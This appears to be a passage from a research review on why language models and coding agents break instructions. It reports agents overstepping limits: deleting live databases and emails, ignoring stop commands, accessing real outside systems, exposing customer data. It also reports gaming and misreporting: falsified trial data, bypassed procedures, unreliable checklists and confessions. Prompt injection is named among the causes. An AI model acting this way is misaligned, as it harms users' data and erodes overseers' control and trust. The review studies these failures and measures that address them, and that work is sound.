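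### Checklists and promises

Kruthof's prompts also asked the models to include a checklist of the constraints, and most final proposals had one. The checklist is in the same message as the proposal, so it is closer to the moment of action than a probe on a separate copy of the conversation. The judge found 282 breaches among the five commercial models. The checklists included the broken constraint in up to 229 of those cases, marked it as met in 223, and never flagged a breach.

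Partial matching could explain this. A model that compares its proposal with a constraint and accepts a close enough fit should tick off constraints it has broken only slightly. But the checklists also flagged none of the 4,052 satisfied constraints they listed. Because they never flagged a problem, the ticks aren't evidence that the model compared anything. It may have added them simply because such lists usually have them. The model and the judge may also have disagreed about what counts as a breach, since most breaches were mild.

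Agents can also break instructions they have agreed to follow. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares what agents agreed to do with logs of what they did. In the main test, six models had to check 50 files one at a time but had a tool that could process them in a batch. With the default wording, no model followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and bypassed it in all ten of its sessions.

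It is unclear how firmly those sessions required the procedure, because Shin gives the default wording as "check these files". With wording that told the agent not to read in batches, compliance rose to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, 93% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 90% for Mistral Small. It rose to only 10% for Llama 3.3 70B and stayed at zero for GPT-4o. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to 74.7%. Most of the models could therefore follow the procedure but used the batch tool when it was available.

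A shortcut can't explain all the failures. In another task, which had no batch tool, agents had to find and mask personal data before analysing a file, and they followed this order in only 4% of sessions. They complied in 97% of sessions when they had to record a reason for each decision. Shin argues that training rewards what a model writes rather than what it does, so models learn to follow procedures that show up in the text. But explaining a decision is close to what models do anyway, so the 97% may partly reflect default behaviour. There were no sessions without the instruction to compare against.

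Agreeing to a request is a default behaviour. A model can build "Yes, I will read each file individually" from the words of the request, just as it can answer a recall probe by copying. The models' accounts of their finished work were no better as evidence. Nine people judged from the models' text alone whether the agent had complied, and the majority verdict was wrong for all 15 compliant sessions. The models in this study are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may more often do what they agree to do, but confirming that would require checking the logs.

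### Rules a model follows but cannot state

A model can also obey a rule that it fails to report. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* describes two ways of training Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One trained the model to imitate recipes that used substitutes, and the other rewarded it for leaving the five ingredients out. Neither method involved telling the model that there was a rule.

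Imitation and training with rewards both taught the model to leave out all five ingredients for about 90% of dishes. But both made it worse at listing the ingredients that a traditional chef would use and it would avoid. It named an average of 0.16 of the five after imitation and 0.07 after training with rewards.

The untrained model had no such rule to report, so its higher score can't measure knowledge of a constraint. The score probably declined because the model had learned not to mention the ingredients at all, and stating the rule requires words such as "butter". When asked what a professional chef would use, the untrained model included at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes. This fell to 36% after imitation and 14% after training with rewards.

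The same study trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity which ingredients it would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for guesses based only on how often the model avoided each ingredient. The model's own answers about what it would use were more accurate, at 87.8%. These figures are difficult to interpret because the model avoided garlic in only 19% of cases in this part of the study, which doesn't fit a model that leaves out all five ingredients for about 90% of dishes.

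A change in an agent's behaviour is better evidence that it registered a rule than what it says about the rule, whether the rule comes from training or from an instruction file. McMillan's agents wrote the comment "// @tracked" only when an instruction file required it, so each comment shows that the agent had registered the rule.

### Attention to the constraint

Attention weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) used them in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* to study why adding constraints makes models worse at their tasks. They took problems a model had solved and derived constraints that its correct answers already satisfied, such as avoiding a certain word or meeting a length requirement. They then gave the model the same problems with those constraints added.

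The first answer showed that the model could solve the problem within the constraints, but it sometimes failed the second time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again solved 96.7% of the maths problems and 85.0% of the questions that required combining several facts. In one failure, it worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, then gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

To see how much the models drew on the constraints, Qi and colleagues calculated a constraint attention score for each token of the answer. Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, which weigh the earlier tokens separately. For one head, the calculation starts with the smallest set of tokens that together receive at least half of the attention. The next step is to find what share of that set belongs to the constraints and divide it by the constraints' share of the whole context. In symbols,

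score = (|T ∩ C| / |T|) / (|C| / N),

where T is the set of high-attention tokens, C is the set of constraint tokens and N is the number of tokens in the context. The last step is to average the result over all the heads in the model's final four layers.

Suppose a context of 1,000 tokens includes 50 constraint tokens (5%). If 20 tokens receive half of a head's attention and three of them are constraint tokens (15%), the score is 3, because constraint tokens are three times as common among those 20 as in the whole context. A score of 1 would mean that constraint tokens received no special attention.

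Qi and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers to maths problems in seven models. The incorrect answers had higher scores for attention to the constraints at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much of this attention interferes with the reasoning.

"Failure" here means a wrong answer to the problem, so this result does not show that models attend more to the constraints they break. A model can follow the constraints and still get the problem wrong. When Qi and colleagues required up to 16 keywords in an answer, models satisfied more than 94% of the requirements on average but solved only 84% of the problems. If shallow processing causes models to break a constraint, their attention to it should be low in the runs that break it. Testing this would require comparing those runs with runs that followed the same constraint.

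The link between attention and wrong answers is also only a correlation, since the researchers observed the attention without changing it. Awkward constraints could both attract attention and make a problem harder. A model that has already made a mistake might also look back at its instructions, so the error would cause the attention. To test whether attention causes the errors, researchers would have to raise or lower the attention on the constraint tokens, keep the problem the same and see whether the answers changed.

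The formula also raises the score as the answer grows, because the constraints make up a smaller share of the context. In the example above, if the context grew to 2,000 tokens and the same three constraint tokens stayed among the top 20, the score would double to 6. This may explain part of the rise that Qi and colleagues saw in both correct and incorrect answers and, if the incorrect answers were longer, part of the gap between them.

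Even a perfect measure of attention would not show whether a model used an instruction. A high weight on a token means that the calculation drew on it, but does not show how the information affected the output. A low weight is also ambiguous, because the content of a rule can reach the output by another route. For example, an agent that has written "this project uses print" in its plan can later attend to that sentence and barely attend to the instruction file.

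### Conflicts that agents noticed

Sometimes an agent's output shows whether it noticed something. In Xu and Wu's projects, where the instruction file was out of date, Claude Code usually followed the file while reporting that the code didn't match it. In one reply it listed existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", so it had noticed the mismatch and concluded that the code was wrong.

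Claude Code obeyed its instructions, but the case still shows that an agent can notice a conflict and act as if it had seen only one side. Xu and Wu attribute the choice to how the two sources reach the model. The file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of an agent.

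Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict, but it evidently noticed it more often than it said. In 20 runs it rewrote existing modules to match the file, which it could hardly have done without registering the difference. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. The sentence that gave the code precedence also included a request to point out every inconsistency, and when that sentence was present, Codex CLI named the conflicts in all 80 runs. The request may also have made it look harder for conflicts.

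An agent can also recognise a risk and decide that its instructions require it to go on. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong et al., 2026) describes a run in which a user asked the agent to make private support files available without a login. The agent recognised in its reasoning that this would expose customers' data, and it considered pausing. It then decided that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out asking for confirmation, and published the change. In another run, the same model with the same software decided that working autonomously did not mean setting aside its judgement about safety, and it stopped. The example shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does.

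Performance targets can have a similar effect. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint helps an agent reach its target. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial must invite only patients who meet the medical criteria. The user wants at least 50 invitations a day, but only 30 patients qualify. Another 25 have a test result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0.

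MiniMax-M2.7 stated both numbers correctly in its reasoning. It then suggested, without evidence, that the 25 results were probably data entry errors, and replaced them with values below the limit. Its response resembles that of the models that read "permanently infertile" and decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile. In both cases, the models registered the condition and then found a reason to change it.

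Across 12 models, a panel of AI judges found intentional violations in anywhere from 0% of runs (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20). No person checked the judges' scores. In two nearly identical tasks, the same models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in 4.5% when preparing an application to renew a research grant, so inability probably doesn't explain the violations.

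Li and colleagues then asked each model, in a separate session, to judge its own runs. The models judged 247 of their 298 violations unethical, with rates from 60.9% for gpt-oss-20b to 95.7% for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. Li and colleagues call this pattern "deliberative misalignment", but their test has the same weakness as a recall probe. When judging, the model sees the whole run and is asked about misconduct, whereas during the run it had a target to meet and was not asked that question. A model that judged every run unethical would also score 100% on this measure.

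The models could evidently recognise most of the violations, but they may not have done so at the time. Li and colleagues suggest that in some runs the agent focused so heavily on the target that it didn't consider the relevant norm. That would be much closer to shallow processing than to a deliberate choice.

### What written reasoning leaves out

The clinical trial is an unusually clear case because the model wrote down the limit before evading it. A constraint mentioned in the reasoning has registered, but an unmentioned one may have registered too, because a model doesn't have to write down everything that influences its output. Codex CLI's omission of conflicts is one example, although it concerns final replies rather than reasoning. Shin also cites earlier research in which models' stated reasoning differed from the computation behind their answers, so even a constraint that appears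 in the reasoning may not have affected what the model did next.

Comparing runs with and without the rule avoids relying on the model's own account, but it works best when the model complies. If an agent breaks a rule and does exactly what it would have done without it, the finished work is the same whether the agent overlooked the rule or considered and rejected it. Any evidence that the agent registered the rule would have to be in the process that led to the work.

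Psychologists have studied whether people who missed an error in a sentence still registered it, by looking for signs in their eye movements. Researchers could test a model in a similar way by comparing its internal activity just before it acts in runs where it broke the rule and runs where the rule was absent. If a classifier could not tell the two apart, the rule probably had little influence by that point. If it could, researchers would still need to change that activity and see whether the agent's behaviour changed, because a model's internal activity can contain information that doesn't affect what it does.

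## Reports of deployed agents ignoring instructions

When an agent breaks a rule in ordinary use, researchers can rarely rerun the task without the rule or examine the model's internal activity. They usually have only the user's account, a few screenshots and whatever the agent wrote afterwards.

### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. It excludes duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, where people report software faults, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Confirmed harm appears in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrate a possible attack and 83 point out a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage.

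The researchers read 100 reports to define a set of causes, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels. One report could have several causes. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the software around it in 218 (for example, a filter that let a harmful command through), and the user's approval of actions in 105. Within the 168, the labels were as follows:

| Cause | Reports | What it covers |
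|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | Deleting files when asked to archive them |
| Wrong scope | 50 | Deleting a whole project's code when asked to delete only files the agent had created |
| Incorrect tool use | 27 | Wiping a drive through a badly quoted command |
| Instruction ignored | 38 | Breaking an instruction, sometimes after acknowledging it |
| Instruction evicted | 28 | Losing an instruction when the software compacts the context |
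| Prompt injection | 21 | Obeying text that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page |

In 56 reports, the agent had not followed an explicit instruction. The counts for the "ignored" and "evicted" labels add up to 66, so at least ten reports have both. An agent might break a rule early in a session and again after compaction has removed the rule from its context. Eviction doesn't count as shallow processing, because the rule is no longer there to process. The "ignored" reports are closer to shallow processing, but they include agents that had acknowledged the instruction, so the agents had noticed at least some of those rules.

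The 56 reports probably don't include every broken constraint either. Zhong and colleagues illustrate wrong scope with a case like "Delete only the files you created", which contains an explicit limit. An agent that deletes files instead of archiving them could also be making a Moses-like error, since deleting and archiving are both ways of clearing away old files. But it might equally have understood the request and chosen the wrong command.

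These figures can't be used to calculate how often agents ignore instructions, because people don't file a report when an agent obeys them. People also report only the failures that they notice, blame on the agent and consider worth publishing, so a wiped drive is far more likely to appear than a stray logging call. Differences between products may also reflect how many people use each one. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Copilot for 28, but if Claude Code had ten times as many users, it would have fewer reports per user.

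### Complaints in session logs

Complete session logs at least show how much work the complaints came from. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and 16,118 episodes remained after a second check. In 38.3% of these, or about 6,200, the agent had violated an explicit constraint. That averages about three violations for every ten sessions, although one session could contain several.

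This count still can't show what share of rules agents break, because it leaves out every rule they followed. It also covers only developers who chose to make their logs public, and it misses anyone who quietly fixed the problem.

It is hard to tell from the logs why agents violated constraints. Tang and colleagues attributed 73.7% of the violations to "instruction-following failure", a residual category for clear instructions that the agent received and didn't follow. That category could include rules that the agent overlooked, lost track of or deliberately set aside. They attributed only 4.9% to a default overriding the developer's constraint, as when an agent added checks for unusual cases to a script that the developer wanted kept minimal. Defaults may have caused more violations than that, because the AI judge could identify them as the cause only when this was visible in the log. Human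 experts also found causes hard to label. Two experts agreed on the cause in 65% of a sample, and the judge matched their final answer in 72%.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes of all kinds became less frequent per user message, but constraint violations made up a growing share of them. Agents may have improved faster at writing correct code than at following rules. The models and the mix of tools also changed, so the trend is hard to interpret.

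### A deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when it was not supposed to change the live system. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, and that it had violated an explicit instruction not to proceed without human approval.

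The agent could have complied by doing nothing, so inability can't explain this failure. But Lemkin's posts don't show whether the freeze was in the model's context at the time. He had been working on the application for days, long enough for the software to have dropped or summarised earlier messages. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), he wrote on 20 July that the agent had broken the freeze again, during the first conversation of the day. If he had just restated the freeze, gradual forgetting probably doesn't explain the second breach, but only a log of the context could confirm that.

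Lemkin also said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this", apparently referring to its filling a 4,000-record database with fictional people. It seems unlikely that a model overlooked the same prohibition eleven times, though some of the repetitions may have dropped out of its context before it acted.

The agent may not have realised that it was working on live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, and the company began automatically separating development and production databases. If the agent mistook the live database for a test copy, it might have considered the deletion harmless, although a freeze on all actions should still have stopped it. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* also reports Masad's statement that the agent lacked access to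 the right internal documents. That could explain why it wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but it doesn't explain well why the agent broke the freeze.

### An instruction lost from an inbox

There is better evidence about the cause of an incident in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting her email in bulk. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that the size of her inbox had triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

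Her explanation fits the workflow's history. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. It failed only on the inbox large enough to trigger compaction. A summary that kept "archive or delete" but dropped the condition would have turned an unusual request into an ordinary one. If a language model wrote the summary, as is common, that model may have processed the condition shallowly, even though the condition never reached the model that deleted the emails.

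But this compaction can't explain why the agent kept going when Yue told it to stop. She sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes, after the deletions had begun. The software may have held her messages until the agent finished its current run of commands, or the model may have received them and continued anyway.

A conflicting instruction might also have contributed. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. Lost context is the best explanation for the first deletions, and the later ones remain unexplained.

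### Evidence that models explained away

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Their prompts said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Like people who answer the Moses question, the models started from a false premise. The prompts did not say which systems were off limits, so these were not simple cases of breaking a stated rule.

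Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. To find out whether the model could recognise evidence that they were real, the researchers showed each output from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. It treated the outputs as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address whether they were real in the other 27%.

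This comparison alone doesn't rule out a failure to notice, because the researchers' question, like a recall probe, told the fresh copies what to look for. But the model sometimes noted signs of the real internet and then explained them away. Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the surroundings were real. At one point, this raised the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the harmful action about as often as before. If it had merely failed to notice the evidence, making the evidence more noticeable should have changed what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real made it abandon its original plan.

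Mythos 5 therefore behaved more like the model that explained away the rabbits' infertility than like a reader who misses the error in a Moses illusion question. Claude Opus 4.7, another model in the incidents, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed almost without question that the company was part of the exercise.

A reminder's effect depended on its timing, as in the experiments on fading constraints. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the latest text in its context, but in only 40% if three turns of its own work followed it.

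Anthropic was assessing its own models and relied heavily on AI graders. It has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR.

### Agents' explanations of their own failures

Anthropic reported in July that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed. The July conclusion at least drew on reasoning the model wrote during the incidents, whereas reports from users often rely on an explanation the agent wrote after the damage was done.

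Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that in April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of his company, PocketOS, in nine seconds. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had violated. The Freedom of the Press Foundation quotes it as saying "I guessed instead of verifying". According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch and used an access token it had found. The company had not realised that the token allowed such a deletion.

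These details suggest that the agent misjudged what its command would do, and so may not have recognised that a rule against destructive actions applied. But it might instead have recognised the risk and gone ahead. We can't tell from its confession which happened, and The Verge warns that some details of the incident come from the chatbot itself.

An agent's explanation of what it did is weak evidence because the model produces it afterwards, in a new calculation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this calculation draws on whatever caused the original decision. The model may just construct a plausible story from the record in front of it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it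 had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

An agent that has lost an instruction can still admit to breaking it if the user's complaint repeats the instruction. "Why did you ignore my instruction not to delete anything?" both states the rule and presupposes that the agent ignored it. Yue's agent may have been responding to a complaint of this kind. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* describes screenshots in which the agent admitted violating her instructions and apologised, although by her account it had lost the original instruction before it began deleting.

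*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging an author's age, told them the true age and recorded how they explained their errors. The models blamed the text or the setup, rather than themselves, in only 4 of 603 sessions, so an apology is likely whatever caused the failure. Models' answers also depend on how a question is worded. In Anthropic's assessment, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note.

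Self-explanations still contain some information. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that they helped people and AI judges predict how a model would answer altered versions of a question. But an explanation can help with such predictions without identifying what caused a particular failure.

Training can make models report more reliably whether they broke a rule. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to follow each answer with a separate report that lists its instructions and judges whether it followed them. OpenAI rewarded these reports only for honesty. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Almost all of these missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the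 model hadn't realised its mistake. The reports are therefore least reliable for the failures most relevant to shallow processing, because a model that overlooks a rule while working may overlook it again when checking its answer.

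## What makes models follow instructions more closely

Paying people for correct answers barely reduced the Moses illusion, but asking them how Moses differs from Noah helped them notice the error. In models, thinking mode is roughly like extra effort, and restating a rule is roughly like a targeted cue. Developers can also train a model to follow rules, or check its work with ordinary software. Any of these can raise compliance, but a model that complies more hasn't always read its instructions more closely.

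### Thinking mode

In an early study, *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with and without a prompt to reason step by step before answering. With the prompt, 13 of the 14 followed fewer of the simple constraints in IFEval, and all of them did worse on ComplexBench, whose 1,150 instructions combine constraints that depend on one another.

These are some of the IFEval results, including those for two of the remedies the researchers tried. In one, the model reviewed its reasoning and answer and could revise them. In the other, a separately trained classifier decided whether the model should reason.

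| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning, then review | Reasoning if classifier advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 65.1% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 88.3% | 84.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 90.4% |

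The best model's score barely dropped, and turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode made just as little difference (90.2%). The large drops came from models that were prompted to reason, and that prompt gave them one more instruction to follow.

The classifier helped mostly by switching reasoning off, so we can't learn much from its success about how to make a model read instructions closely. Having a model review its answer is more like having it read the instructions a second time. On IFEval, this raised about half of the models above their scores without reasoning, but on the more complicated ComplexBench it lowered most models' scores. Showing models corrected examples was unreliable, and cut Llama 3.1 70B's IFEval score from 77.3% to 44.5%. Letting models decide when to reason worked better on ComplexBench than on IFEval, though they often chose to reason when it didn't help.

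Li and colleagues also measured how much attention the models paid to the constraints while writing the answer. If C is the set of constraint tokens and aⱼ is the attention weight on token j, their measure for one layer and one step is

constraint attention = (1 / |C|) × Σ aⱼ, summed over the tokens j in C.

Attention to the constraints was usually lower after reasoning. In one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drop was larger on average when reasoning had made compliance worse than when reasoning had improved it. This links attention to broken constraints, as an account based on shallow processing would predict. Qi and colleagues had earlier linked attention to wrong answers.

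Part of the drop occurs because attention weights add up to 1 across the context, so several hundred tokens of reasoning leave less attention for everything before them. Length alone doesn't easily explain why the drop was larger in the failures, since the researchers found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and compliance. As with Qi and colleagues' result, though, the link between a larger drop and failure is only a correlation.

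In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that compliance fell as reasoning grew longer. They added one to three constraints, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase, to each of 420 maths problems. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in only 50.7% of its answers.

Problem difficulty could explain the link between longer reasoning and lower compliance, because hard problems call for longer reasoning and also had lower compliance. The researchers therefore made a small model reason for longer on easy problems by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. As they increased the number of additions from two to eight, the model met steadily fewer constraints. This is better evidence that extra reasoning can reduce compliance, although forced reasoning may be less useful than reasoning the model produces on its own.

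*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3 on the same IFEval prompts with thinking mode on and off. Thinking lowered the share of prompts with every constraint met by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. But between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass, and these changes mostly cancelled out.

Thinking raised compliance by 5.3 points for constraints that require counting or planning across the whole answer, such as a total word count or a set number of highlighted sections. It lowered compliance by 8.5 points for constraints on exact form, such as writing only in capitals, avoiding commas or ending with a fixed phrase.

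Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, so some difference between the groups was inevitable. The same pattern in all four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family is better evidence. With thinking on, their compliance rose by 10.6 to 20.1 points on counting and planning constraints and fell by 5.3 to 9.6 points on exact-form constraints. Overall, thinking helped three of the models and made no difference to the fourth.

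Much of the loss on exact form may come from longer answers rather than from how the model reads the instructions. Thinking sometimes made answers much longer, and each extra word is another chance to break a rule against commas or lower-case letters. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the losses is mainly of historical interest. The mixed pattern may have continued after that. On BullshitBench, which includes models from 2026, more reasoning hurt slightly more often than it helped.

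### Reasoning about the task but not the rule

An agent fixing the customer import could write pages of reasoning about empty dates without considering how to report a skipped record. Extra reasoning adds computation, but the model may use all of it on the bug.

Training can make models follow instructions less closely. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers to maths problems, its average maths score rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of answers that met every constraint in the instructions fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. The reward did not depend on meeting the constraints, so training did not reinforce checking them.

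In *Light-IF*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2025) attribute poor compliance in reasoning models mainly to "lazy reasoning". They trained models to preview an instruction's constraints and then check their answers against those constraints, and they report large improvements across model sizes. The extra reasoning is about the instruction, so it is closer to a targeted cue than to a general increase in reasoning effort.

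Even reasoning about a constraint may not be enough to make a model follow it. Senthil Kumar used a small search model to score how closely each part of the reasoning matched the constraint. The best match usually came in the first third of the reasoning. For counting and planning constraints, the strength of the match had almost no relation to compliance (r ≈ 0.02). The match was strongest on average in the 39 cases where the model met such a constraint without thinking but broke it with thinking. This group is small, and the score measures only whether the reasoning is on topic, but the result suggests that the model had processed many of these constraints.

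Senthil Kumar tested whether the way a model processes the prompt affects compliance by copying internal activity from a run that met a constraint into a run that broke it. Each copy covered one component of the model, and only the stage before the model wrote any reasoning. The model then wrote a new response. At least one copy restored compliance in 52% of cases where the model had broken an exact-form constraint only with thinking on, and in 31% of cases where it had broken a counting or planning constraint only with thinking off.

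A model's activity while it reads the prompt can therefore determine whether it follows a rule. But the copies may not have improved how the model read the rule. In the exact-form cases, the copied activity came from a run with thinking off, so it may have carried over that mode's style of answering. Senthil Kumar also tried dozens of copies per case, so some may have worked by luck.

### Restating the rule or asking for care

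Fu and colleagues also tried adding "Wait" and repeating the constraint after the model had finished reasoning, just before it answered. The share of Qwen3-32B's answers that met every constraint rose from 43.8% to 59.3%. In the earlier test, "Wait" alone had reduced compliance in a smaller model, so the repeated constraint probably produced the gain. As with other reminders, the gain doesn't show why the model had been breaking the constraint.

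Mittal's prominent format combined a labelled constraint, which is a targeted cue, with a closing reminder, which is a general one. Mittal did not test the two cues separately with a single constraint. In the smaller experiment that added only the reminder, the reminder's effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20. This suggests that the reminder was not the main reason the prominent format worked.

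Firmer wording is also targeted, but it may work for a different reason. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) covers conflicts between the system prompt and the user's request. When the system prompt explicitly ruled out overriding its constraint, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Even stricter wording lowered it to 85.0%. With the strictest wording, DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen3-235B rose from 70.6% to 82.0%. This kind of wording specifies which instruction takes priority, so it can help a model that had read the constraint correctly but ranked it below the user's request.

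General warnings also have some effect. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an explicit safety reminder reduced unsafe actions in most of the agents tested, but helped much less with some types of risk than others. The reminder could make agents read more closely, or just make them more reluctant to act.

None of these studies compares a general appeal with a targeted cue on the same tasks. A direct test would give agents the print rule in an ordinary instruction file, then add one of three sentences just before the work begins: a request to follow every rule carefully, a repetition of the print rule, or an explanation that the old scheduler keeps only printed text. If models resemble people, the explanation should help most. The test would also need projects where logging is correct, to identify agents that had only become more likely to use print everywhere.

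### Training on added constraints

Developers can also make rule-following part of a model's training. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. When a model had no specific training in following instructions, it earned no reward on over half of the agentic tasks because it had broken constraints in the system message before its code was evaluated. The report's list of reward checks covers problems such as malformed commands and failed tests, but not system-message constraints in general, so it is unclear which constraints the models lost reward for breaking.

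To make its Laguna models follow instructions more closely, Poolside had a language model write extra requirements suited to each coding task and added them to the system message. Other models then produced examples that solved the task and met the requirements, and Poolside trained the Laguna models on these examples before reinforcement learning. A judge model checked compliance with each requirement separately.

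Poolside tested different versions of this training on a standard set of bug-fixing tasks with added requirements. The models followed more of the requirements and fixed more of the bugs, but the report gives no figures. If the improvement is real, a model can follow rules more closely without getting worse at its main task. However, Poolside generated the test requirements in the same way as the training ones, so the models may have improved only on similar rules. The report also doesn't include runs without the requirements, which would have shown how many of them went against the models' defaults.

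Training can improve compliance without making a model better at noticing constraints. *AbstentionOPSD* found that training mostly changed what the model did after recognising that a problem had no answer. In the recipe experiment in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, compliance rose while the model became worse at stating the rule. Adding a small amount (2%) of training in describing the constraints did not restore that ability.

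### Checks outside the model

A developer who needs the print rule followed could have a program reject any new code that uses the logging library. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) automates this by using language models to turn the rules in an instruction file into small checking programs. Some inspect the code or the dependencies between its parts, and others intercept commands before they run. For example, the instruction file for Microsoft's VS Code editor forbids the command "npm run compile". An agent that tries it gets an error message that quotes the rule and points to the correct procedure.

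Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 projects, with GPT-5.2 as the coding model. The agent always had the instruction file in its context. It received no feedback, feedback from ContextCov's checks, or feedback from a second model, Claude Opus 4.5. When it received feedback, it had up to five rounds to correct its work. The final code had no violations in 67.0% of tasks without feedback, 88.3% with the checks and 50.3% with the second model.

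The 88.3% is partly a result of the method, because the agent fixed its code using feedback from the same checks that scored the final version. The checks also raise false alarms. Human reviewers confirmed 82.8% of 384 flagged problems they examined in the projects' existing code.

The 50.3% is more doubtful because Sharma reports exactly the same results, 151 clean patches out of 300 and an average of 1.01 problems, for the second model's verdict on that code. The checks and the model are unlikely to agree so exactly by chance, so the figure may not come from the checks. The second model rated 30.1% of the patches made with the checks as clean, almost the same as the 29.2% for patches made without feedback. The agent may mainly have learned to satisfy the standard used in whichever kind of feedback it received.

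When the agent breaks a rule, the check's error message reminds it of that specific rule. The checks don't make the agent read the instruction file any better, so on its first attempt it may still overlook the rule, even with the same file in its context. If a check blocks a command, the project is safe from that command even if the agent doesn't understand the rule at all.

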